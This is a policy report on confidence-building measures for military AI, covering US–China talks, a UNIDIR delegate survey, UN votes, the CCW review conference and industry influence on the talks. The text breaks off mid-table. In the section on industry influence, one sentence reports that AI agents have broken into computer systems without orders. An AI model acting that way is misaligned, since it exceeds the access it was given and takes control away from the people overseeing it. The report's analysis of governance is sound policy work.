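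Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a view between the two. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. On this view, demanding a treaty first would probably leave them with nothing. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

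The American risk reduction centre also started small, but it had a defined task, trained staff and daily messages from its early years. As publicly described, the US–China channel has none of these yet. Naming the offices at each end and sending a daily test message would take little effort and reveal no secrets. If the two governments had not done even that after a year, the sceptics would clearly have the stronger case.

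## What governments say they would accept

The AI channel between Washington and Beijing is bilateral, so most other governments can only join wider arrangements. Evidence of what they would accept comes from a 2024 UNIDIR exercise, in which a group of diplomats scored possible measures, and from several UN votes on military AI since then. The diplomats' scores were more favorable than some of the votes.

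### The 2024 survey

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop with delegates from countries in all the UN's regional groups. The rules barred participants from attributing remarks, so Puscas reports the views without naming countries. The ten measures she had suggested, six of them in two versions, made sixteen options. The delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability, meaning whether it was politically acceptable and feasible, and for impact, meaning how much good they expected it to do.

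| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practice on writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Convene experts on AI risks across disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Track II exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish best practice on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
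| Military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Pay to train experts who review the legality of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen national controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on limits in high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Exchanges between national experts on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
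| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found it easiest to accept things that a government can do at home or share when it chooses. Puscas suggests that national strategies ranked highest for acceptability because many states still lack one and writing one carries little political risk. Delegates expected agreed limits on high-risk uses to have the most impact, but she suspects that these lost some support because they would involve a joint political commitment. Military talks deal with similar dangers but commit states only to talking, and they scored well for both acceptability and impact.

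Delegates also somewhat preferred paying to train other countries' legal reviewers over publishing how their own reviews work. The same reluctance to disclose has been a problem for the biological weapons declarations.

Low scores are harder to interpret. A government might mark down a code of conduct for autonomous weapons because it wants no rules at all, but Puscas points out that some supporters of a treaty may also have done so, for fear that promoting a code would weaken their case. A new expert group may have scored poorly partly because small delegations cannot staff every meeting. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Others gave new institutions high marks, and some thought parallel talks were probably inevitable on such a complex subject.

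Puscas does not say how many people responded or which countries they represented, and she calls the results illustrative. With twenty respondents, for example, an average would move by 0.1 if two of them changed their scores by one point. The difference between 3.4 and 3.5 therefore means almost nothing. The gap between the scores for a national strategy and a new expert group is more believable, because closing it would take 24 such changes.

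Averages are also a poor guide to which measures rivals would accept. Suppose nine of ten delegates give military talks a 4, and the tenth, from the country that worries the others, gives them a 1. The average is 3.7, as high as any in the table, but the talks that matter most, those with the tenth country, would not happen. UNIDIR's published scores do not show which country gave which mark, so readers cannot tell whether any two adversaries agreed.

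It is somewhat unclear what the delegates were scoring. A diplomat might give a measure a 4 for acceptability because her own government would adopt it or because she thinks most governments would. Participants said that most of the measures were desirable in theory and that their answers reflected what seemed feasible and useful at the time. The list also did not include a crisis hotline, the measure Washington and Beijing later chose, so the survey does not show how governments in general would have received it.

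### Regional or global talks

The delegates repeatedly discussed where talks should start. Those who favoured regional talks pointed to cybersecurity, where the OSCE and the Organization of American States had developed measures. Some noted that small groups of states had already launched AI initiatives outside the UN, and asked whether the UN should be the main forum.

Others wanted global talks, partly because malicious actors could "move to other countries that do not have constraints" if only some regions had rules. This is a good argument about proliferation, since a company or armed group can look for the country with the weakest controls. It is much less relevant to a stray drone, which mainly concerns the states on either side of a border.

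Delegates also observed that CBMs have historically been agreements between adversaries, made either directly or through the UN. That is a problem for regional groups made up mostly of friendly states. The OSCE has the advantage of including both Russia and the NATO countries, but it has not been able to keep Russia in the Vienna Document's information exchange.

Most participants saw regional and global talks as complementary. Several wanted wide participation from poorer countries and from states that do not develop AI, and called for help to "close the gaps" in expertise. One reason was that some voluntary measures might later become binding, leaving governments without specialists bound by rules they had hardly helped to write.

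### How governments voted

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after earlier talks in smaller groups, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution that encouraged voluntary sharing of knowledge with developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons. The draft before the Assembly listed 22 sponsors, including the United States. The Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions (*Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, 2024). Only North Korea and Russia had opposed it in the First Committee, which handles disarmament (UN, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

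In 2025 the Assembly voted on a follow-up, whose main practical result was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. This time the United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation, quoted by Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", and called attempts to decide the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

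The United States has made the same objection outside the military field. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. AP (2026) reported that an American official told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

A three-day meeting with no power to decide anything could hardly have controlled American forces, so the objection makes sense only as a warning about what might follow. That warning has some basis, because the 2024 resolution led to a report, the report to the Geneva meeting, and the meeting to a further round of talks. But none of these steps has obliged any government to change what its armed forces do.

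The American votes are a poor guide to what Washington will accept from a rival in private. It agreed on the incident channel with China within a year of opposing the three-day Geneva meeting, and the channel requires more of it than the meeting would have. Its stated objection is to the UN as a forum. Governments that want American participation may therefore have more success with bilateral measures, or with a small group in which nobody can outvote the United States.

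Russia has given a different reason for opposing Assembly resolutions, at least on autonomous weapons. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia's delegate argued in 2023 that a resolution on them would undermine the expert group states had created under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so Russia can block a decision there, whereas in the Assembly it can be outvoted.

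The table's 2025 counts come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The source for the latest vote on autonomous weapons is *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

| Subject and body | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
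| Military AI, Assembly, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea and Russia, judging by the committee vote |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
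| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained in all three votes on autonomous weapons. On military AI in general it neither opposed the resolutions nor abstained.

The resolution on nuclear command had much less support than the others. In this resolution, which Mexico proposed, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states eliminate the weapons. About 69% of the states that voted or abstained supported it, compared with 94% for the resolution on military AI in the same session. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and Bjertén and Varella point out that some of these states' allies also opposed it or abstained.

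Three of the opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that promise. It covers command, control and communications systems as a whole, and it ties its demand to the abolition of nuclear weapons. Either difference could explain why a government would reject a text so close to its own policy. The lesson for CBMs is probably that nuclear-armed states would rather make such promises on their own, or to one another, than accept demands for them from a majority that has no nuclear weapons.

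Responses to the UNIDIR survey had hinted that governments would back talks more readily than limits. The votes only partly support this, because the resolutions on autonomous weapons, which anticipated negotiations on rules, received almost as much support as the one that arranged a meeting. However, many of the governments that backed them do not make such weapons, so they gave up little by voting in favour.

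### The Geneva exchanges

The United States had opposed the meeting, which took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and did not attend. Experts told governments about current uses of AI, including the targeting software that American forces had used against Iran. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants raised the familiar worry that faster decisions make escalation more likely.

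The governments then considered possible responses, from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus. Russia's representative adamantly opposed anything binding, but most agreed that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months working out what the Assembly should do next. In October 2026 the First Committee settled on structured dialogues in 2027 and 2028.

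After the June meeting, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) wrote in *AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges could grow into a more permanent forum and bring scattered initiatives together. They doubted this would be easy, because the great powers are reluctant to write norms jointly. The move from one meeting to a series suggests the talks have some momentum. But a CBM between the leading military powers needs those powers' agreement, which the talks cannot provide without the United States.

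The Assembly has so far chosen exchanges, which is unsurprising given the survey. Delegates in 2024 liked exchanges and gave their lowest marks to a new UN expert group. For the dialogues to produce measures, somebody will have to bring specific proposals that participants can test, such as an incident form or a shared set of invented incidents.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its own multilateral arrangement in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Its voluntary commitments include legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

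Most of the declaration's commitments are measures a state takes at home, the kind the UNIDIR delegates found easiest to accept. This may help explain why so many governments endorsed it. The domestic focus also limits the reassurance the declaration can offer, because nobody checks whether an endorsing government tests its systems, and the governments most likely to misread an American drone have not joined. The declaration may still help allies that operate together agree on standards.

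US support for the declaration is less clear. The administration's complaints about the UN do not apply to a voluntary declaration made outside the UN. But the administration saw three days of talks as a threat to its soldiers' freedom of action, so it may not work hard to recruit new signatories or press existing ones to follow through. Other endorsing countries that want the declaration to matter could publish accounts of how they carry it out, without waiting for the United States.

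### Do CBMs help or replace a treaty?

On autonomous weapons, the debate about CBMs is tied to the debate about a treaty. The CCW expert group put CBMs on its agenda in both 2023 and 2024, and governments that disagree on most other issues have spoken in favour of them. Puscas found that governments' statements on CBMs matched their existing views on a treaty.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, told the CCW in 2022 that CBMs should not substitute for a legally binding instrument. Ten states that proposed a new protocol that year, including Argentina and the Philippines, made the same point. Pakistan argued in 2023 that CBMs draw their meaning from binding rules, which they complement but do not replace.

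The United Kingdom stated in 2023 that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". It added that CBMs did not rule out a treaty, and that states would still need them to put a treaty into practice. Türkiye wanted to prioritise CBMs and move step by step, to create the conditions for going further. In its 2022 paper, Russia said of CBMs only that they have a role in regional and global collective security.

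The worry about substitution is reasonable, because a government under pressure to ban a weapon can offer to exchange information about it instead, and the exchange may take up years of diplomats' time. The Secretary-General's advisory board also found that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, which gives some support to Pakistan's view. But the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1972 naval agreement both lasted for decades without a ban on anything, and Britain is right that a duty officer would not learn from a prohibition whom to call about a stray drone.

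The main question is whether governments that offer CBMs would accept a treaty if CBMs were not available. The firmest opponents almost certainly would not. Russia has voted against every Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons or military AI in the table, including the one that only arranged a meeting, so voluntary measures are not what keeps it from a treaty. The worry that CBMs displace a treaty is more plausible for governments in the middle. At the CCW conference in November 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye all preferred a non-binding agreement, and pressure might move some of them towards a treaty if they had nothing softer to support. Governments do change position. Argentina, for example, helped to propose a binding protocol in 2022 but abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025.

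The dispute need not delay measures for other uses of AI. States are not close to a treaty on software that drafts intelligence reports or recommends targets, so a promise to have a second analyst check such reports would not take the place of a treaty.

### The CCW conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty gained some reason for hope in early September 2026, when 128 countries agreed by consensus on a text from the CCW expert group that could lead to global rules (The Hague Insider, *Consensus in Geneva*, 2026). The text contained elements for a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Reaching agreement involved concessions. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a UN draft in Geneva and removed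 a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva for a week to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. China favoured a binding one "when the conditions have matured", according to the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, cited in Excélsior. She considers the ambiguity deliberate.

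The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. A News reports that the group may recommend the instrument's legal status, including that it be a binding protocol, but no state has promised to accept a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. She also conceded that people could view the result positively or negatively, since the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. She regretted that the conference had not managed to review how states carry out the existing convention, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

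Critics were harsher. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and that Beatrice Fihn of Lex International complained of "pushing the can down the road". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and rejected the American proposal to take five years.

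Accounts differ over who was to blame. Activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Diplomats told The Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary, that Russia had deliberately dragged out the discussions while the American delegation sought wording everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible if Washington wanted an agreement but not a binding one. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it would not support a treaty requiring such control, which would be harder to reinterpret later than a conversation between the two presidents.

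The critics are right that two more years of discussion will protect nobody in the meantime. But the new mandate is stronger than the previous one in a practical respect, because the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than elements of one. Their text could be a voluntary code with provisions for exchanging information, which is close to what the Non-Aligned Movement warned against. Supporters would have to persuade Russia to accept even a voluntary text, because any of the convention's 128 parties can block it.

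The experts' two years of work will largely overlap with the Assembly's dialogues on military AI in 2027 and 2028. A small foreign ministry may have to send the same diplomat to both, and the two sets of talks could easily produce different definitions of an AI incident or human control. Delegates foresaw this problem in 2024 when they resisted new forums.

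## Who takes part in the talks, and the influence of industry

Only governments vote at the UN, but few diplomats know how engineers build targeting systems or how crews use them under pressure. The main forums on military AI therefore invite people who do, including employees of the companies that sell these systems.

### What outsiders can contribute

A supplier chooses a system's design and training data, tests it and often maintains it after delivery. Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies make such choices long before deployment. If an air force promises a neighbouring country that its patrol drones will turn back whenever they lose their radio link, whether they do so depends on the supplier's engineers. A careless update could break the promise without anyone in the defence ministry noticing.

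Companies can also change the course of an operation. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, writes that Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company operates the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area, and Ukraine could not compel him to. During the war with Iran, the satellite imaging company Planet Labs withheld images of the conflict zone at the White House's request. A company may therefore act on its owner's judgement or on its home government's wishes, and diplomats who take its advice need to know which of these the advice reflects.

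Scientists know how the software fails, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI experts from diverse fields should take part directly in writing the rules. Part of the aim is to keep regulation from harming AI research and the AI industry, so scientists also have their own interests to defend.

Officers and crews know how people use the systems, and they may notice faults early, as personnel on exercises did with the Patriot.

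Campaign groups raise the harm to civilians, which suppliers and generals have little reason to bring up. In Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, the group and the Dutch peace organisation PAX argue that decision-support systems speed up attacks so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. Both groups are advocates, and other participants may dispute "impossible", but the people who build and buy the software need to hear the argument.

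### Six kinds of forum

Governments, institutes and one AI company have tried several ways of bringing these people together. The forums differ mainly in who controls the agenda and the final text.

| Forum | Who sets the agenda | Who speaks | Who decides | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN requests for views and informal meetings | States, by resolution | States, with others in writing or as invited speakers | States | The Secretary-General's 2025 report, and dialogues in 2027 and 2028 |
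| REAIM summits | Host governments | States, companies, academics and civil society | Each government, by endorsing the text or not | Three outcome documents |
| Global Commission | The commission, which the Dutch foreign ministry initiated | Its commissioners and experts | The commission | A report with recommendations |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | The two institutions | Invited American and Chinese experts | Nobody with official authority | Lists of terms and proposals |
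| OpenAI–Berkeley workshop | The company and the university | Invited people from industry, government and academia | The authors of the workshop report | Six proposed measures |
| UNIDIR's centre and its forum | UNIDIR, with an advisory council | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | UNIDIR | Industry guidelines and a lexicon, both in preparation |

The UN process is the most open to written submissions. The Assembly's 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views from industry and others as well as from states, and more than a third of the submissions came from outside government. Contributors cannot answer objections through a written submission, but meetings allow more exchange. When the UN held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, experts briefed delegates from 96 states and then discussed the subject with them. Bruun and colleagues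 list civil society, international organisations and academia among the other participants, but no companies.

### The REAIM summits and the Global Commission

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023 and invited companies and civil society from the beginning. REAIM (2023) addressed its Call to Action to industry and "knowledge institutions" as well as governments and listed unintended escalation among the concerns worldwide.

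The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and drew about 2,000 officials and experts. According to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*, 61 countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, and another 30, including China, sent government representatives but did not endorse it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, later counted 63 endorsements for the Blueprint, up from 58 for the 2023 call.

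The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, after the organisers postponed it from September 2025. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, encourages states to work more closely with industry on putting the principles of responsible use into practice. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027, PressAfrik reports.

HCSS makes two fair criticisms of REAIM: it lacks the inclusiveness and formal legitimacy of the UN, and it has not built institutions that could sustain coordination. But REAIM has the advantage that no state can veto its texts, whereas a single state could veto a decision of the CCW expert group. A government that dislikes a REAIM text can still decline to sign it, and a measure meant to prevent a clash with that government then achieves little.

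REAIM's clearest effect has been on the UN. The two governments that started the summits also introduced the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues call the summits and the American-led Political Declaration "incubators for policy action". Now that the UN has its own talks, the summits' role is less clear. According to UNIDIR (2026), its director, Robin Geiss, told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was at an "inflection point".

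The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is a smaller body that advises the REAIM process. Sweijs, in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as an initiative of the Dutch foreign ministry, and HCSS provides its secretariat. In September 2025, after 18 months of work, it published *Responsible by Design*, which makes recommendations to states, armed forces and companies and proposes lasting institutions. The commission can go into more detail than a summit declaration because its members do not need instructions from sixty governments, but no government has to follow its advice.

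Its membership also shows how small this field is. Michael Horowitz, who proposed many of the CBMs for autonomous systems, is a commissioner. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, is one of its experts, and Sofia Romansky, who wrote about the lessons of the EU's AI Act, coordinates the project. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University takes part in both the Brookings dialogue and a UNIDIR roundtable. People who move between forums carry useful ideas with them, but the overlap also means that agreement among UNIDIR, HCSS and the commission does not amount to three independent opinions.

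### Invited experts and UNIDIR's centre

Organizers choose who takes part in Track II dialogues and company workshops. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua lets rivals test ideas such as Sisson's rule on cyberattacks before any official has to defend them, but other countries have no say in it. The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and Berkeley brought in industry, government and academia. Shoker and colleagues reasonably justified this mix by pointing out that a substantial share of AI research happens outside government. They also wanted a clear division between public and private roles in any roadmap, though they left others to draw it up.

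On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Assembly's informal exchanges in Geneva, UNIDIR announced a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that is meant to be permanent. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss attributes the problem more to parallel, unconnected efforts than to a lack of effort. The centre has an advisory council and a consultative forum open to governments, companies, academics and civil society, but UNIDIR runs its work.

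UNIDIR scheduled the forum's launch for 22 October 2026 in New York. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) calls it the first such forum within the UN system and lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines for companies, a lexicon of terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", and the misuse of AI by armed groups. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, according to the Associated Press story *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (Boston 25 News). The lexicon comes closest to what CBMs need, since incident notices depend on shared terms.

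According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*, Geiss named Switzerland and Pakistan as supporters of the forum and said that the institute's funders include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States is a funder even though it opposed the Geneva exchanges and told the First Committee in October that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain. Washington may find the forum easier to accept because it negotiates nothing. American companies could also attend when their government does not. They could explain how their software works, but they could not promise that an American officer would answer a hotline call.

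### How advice becomes influence

In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in November 2026, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun accept that governments benefit from industry's technical knowledge. But they warn that involving companies could lead to a form of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over policies, norms and standards.

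Their essay draws on a longer SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. According to Valori's *IA militare e lobbying*, an Italian summary, the report divides the industry into long-established defence contractors, newer defence firms and start-ups, large technology companies, and foundation model suppliers. All of them use personal contacts, hire people from government or have staff move into government, and send representatives to forums where states discuss rules. SIPRI finds that industry's influence is strongest within countries, where companies and officials meet most often, although companies are putting more effort into international talks.

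Expertise gives a company influence because officials often cannot check what it tells them. Suppose governments are drafting a form for reporting AI accidents, and a supplier's engineer suggests that an accident should count as human error if an operator approved the software's recommendation. The suggestion sounds technical and is partly true, since a person did decide. But it would keep accidents involving automation bias out of the AI records, and perhaps spare the supplier some scrutiny. An official who knew about the Patriot accidents would ask for a form that allows several causes, but others might accept the suggestion.

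SIPRI also lists funding research institutes as a way for companies to shape how the public sees an issue. A grant can do this without changing any findings, by making some questions more likely to be answered than others. Readers seldom notice when a study was never done for lack of funding.

According to SIPRI, newer defence firms present their products as necessary for victory in a contest between East and West, while suppliers of foundation models describe this contest as one between democratic and authoritarian uses of AI. Many of these suppliers have also become more open about the dangers of their own products, but SIPRI thinks they ultimately want to appear to be the only ones able to contain those dangers, so that companies would set the rules.

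This last charge needs care, because a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. AI agents, for example, have broken into computer systems without orders. It makes more sense to look at what the company proposes to do about the danger. A supplier that asks for outside testing and legal duties to report accidents gives up some control that it would keep if it offered only its own internal policy.

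Companies also influence rules through lawsuits and through contract terms that limit how customers may use a product. SIPRI worries that such terms let companies decide what counts as an appropriate military use, while the campaign groups PAX and Privacy International complain that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. These concerns are compatible, because a restriction that a company can drop whenever a contract is at stake offers little lasting protection. That is a reason to set the limit in law.

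Evidence on the scale of lobbying is patchy. In the United States, lobbyists reported representing 774 organisations on AI in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2020, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. That figure covers every sector, including health and finance, and the defence sector's AI lobbying grew more slowly. Some big contractors seem to have added the label "AI" to ships and missile defence programmes they were already lobbying for. The figures show that companies have ready access to American officials, but give little indication of whether anyone has lobbied on confidence-building measures, which are worth far less to a contractor than a weapons programme.

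### Safeguards

SIPRI recommends that states define companies' role in policy talks, adopt their own national or international rules, and train officials to deal with industry on equal terms. The second recommendation is awkward because governments want companies' help partly to write the rules. A government could still decide some things before consulting companies, for instance that a human must approve every strike, and then ask them only how to build systems that comply.

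Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, support considering humanitarian law at the design stage, but warn that states may rely too heavily on suppliers to make military AI "lawful by design". An engineer can build a screen that displays nearby hospitals, but it is a commander's job to decide how much expected harm to civilians is excessive. A state that leaves this decision to a default setting has handed part of that job to the supplier.

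Training is probably the hardest of the three to achieve, because officials change posts often and governments have invested too little in technical skills. SIPRI argues that diplomats should be able to tell a technical contribution from a commercial pitch and know which questions to ask, but does not expect them to match a company's engineers. Another SIPRI essay applies this to procurement. Buying a finished product is faster than commissioning a new one but leaves the armed forces with less control over its design and testing, so officials must be able to recognise exaggerated industry claims before they sign a contract.

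States could also jointly set conditions for companies to take part. SIPRI points to UNESCO's business council on AI ethics, whose members have to make concrete commitments and show how their systems meet existing standards. SIPRI also cites the World Health Organization's framework for working with non-state actors, which Valori presents as a way to admit only companies with sound due diligence and risk assessment. Strict conditions would keep out some firms that only want access, but they might also keep out small suppliers without a compliance department, or the companies whose products cause the most worry, and diplomats would learn little about those.

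SIPRI also wants participants without commercial interests, such as technical universities, research institutes and international organisations. But its report treats research funding as a route of influence, so organisers would need to ask who funds an institute's work.

### Who paid for the research on CBMs

The same question applies to the bodies that produced much of the case for CBMs on military AI. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, disclose that eight governments and Microsoft fund UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, where Puscas works. Microsoft also helped UNIDIR launch its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in March 2024. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members of the roundtable, six of whom work for companies, including two for Microsoft. The list also includes a Russian diplomatic academy, two Chinese institutions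 and the International Committee of the Red Cross, so membership extends well beyond companies. Some members chose not to be listed.

The programme has also helped to frame the official debate. UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series* (2026) describes a conference that built on the roundtable's work and took place a few weeks before 11 April 2025, the UN's deadline for views on military AI. UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note to help states prepare those views, according to Afina and Persi Paoli (2025). The note was useful, especially for small ministries, but it also meant that an institute with a technology company among its funders helped to define the questions that governments answered.

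Puscas's work shows little sign that Microsoft's interests influenced it. Her taxonomy focuses on flaws in the kind of product that technology companies sell. Her ten suggested measures are mostly actions for governments, and none would specifically require suppliers to report accidents. That omission would suit a supplier, but a simpler explanation is that CBMs have traditionally been promises between states.

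Companies are helping to write the planned guidelines for their own conduct. UNIDIR launched the project with the UN human rights office at the A Coruña summit, after the two bodies held a closed roundtable with industry on subjects including "priority areas for governance". In October UNIDIR was still developing the guidelines. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation among its contributors, who make no commitment by contributing, and notes that others prefer to remain unlisted.

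Closed meetings are useful because a company may admit to a testing problem only if its customers and competitors will not hear of it. But readers who do not know which companies contributed cannot judge whether a clause is missing because it was technically difficult or because it would have hurt a company's sales. UNIDIR could keep individual remarks confidential and still publish successive drafts and the names of all contributing companies. Campaigners and independent engineers could then see what had been removed between drafts.

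The OpenAI workshop raises similar doubts. Sarah Shoker, the lead author of its report, led OpenAI's geopolitics team, although Berkeley researchers shared the work. All six measures are voluntary, as CBMs usually are, and companies were already publishing model cards, one of the documents the report recommends. A regulator writing the list might have started with a legal duty to report incidents. The proposals may still be good, but OpenAI's involvement is a reason to ask what the list leaves out.

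Government funders have interests too. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, are among the eight governments that fund the UNIDIR programme. UNIDIR has also advised REAIM's hosts since before the first summit, so it is not an outsider when it praises the summits. SIPRI held a closed dialogue between states and industry in September 2026, two months before it published the essay on capture. Such meetings may explain why SIPRI knows companies' methods well, and they do not disqualify an institute from criticising those companies.

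### Should states decide alone?

States that welcomed industry's contributions have also insisted that decisions on governance "should remain the sole prerogative of states", according to Blanchard and Bruun. Their case is strong for CBMs, because a CBM is a promise about what a country's forces will do, and only its government can keep that promise. Rivals also tend to speak more frankly in private, without suppliers and campaigners in the room.

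Inviting companies may also widen the gap between countries. Gupta notes that the leading AI models come from companies in one or two countries. If each of those companies had a seat, a diplomat from a country without an AI industry could face an American delegation and several American firms, each with more engineers than her ministry.

Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control over a decision does not make it independent. What matters is "informed authority", which includes the ability to set the terms on which companies take part. If SIPRI is right that companies have the most influence at home, closing the Geneva talks to outsiders would leave their best channel open. It would mostly exclude scientists and campaigners, who have fewer contacts in defence ministries. In an open meeting, others can at least contradict what a company says.

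Outsiders have also had good ideas that governments missed or neglected. Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, for example, proposed a Moscow–Washington hotline years before the two governments agreed on one. The two governments negotiated the agreement and ran the hotline themselves, which suggests that governments can take advice widely without giving outsiders a say in the decision.

Some states cannot act alone. Gupta distinguishes the United States and China, which can largely compel their own companies, from middle powers that depend on foreign chips, models and cloud services and inherit the assumptions a foreign team built into the software. According to The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*, a representative of an American company said at a NATO conference in Turkey that a country needs to be only "sovereign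 enough". To make a promise to a neighbour, a country would have to be sovereign enough at least to refuse a software update. A government without that power should get the supplier's agreement in a contract before promising how its drones will behave.

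## How states, companies and civil society could share ownership of norms

A contract can require a supplier to keep a government's promise, but it gives the supplier no say in what the government promises. Some researchers want companies, scientists and campaign groups to help write and maintain norms for military AI. People use "involvement" to describe very different arrangements, so how much difference this would make depends on which arrangement they mean.

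### Four degrees of involvement

Suppose several governments want a common form for reporting accidents with military AI. They could choose among four levels of involvement for a company that makes targeting software.

| Degree | What the company does | What it can stop | What it owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Reads the finished form | Nothing | Whatever the law or its contracts require |
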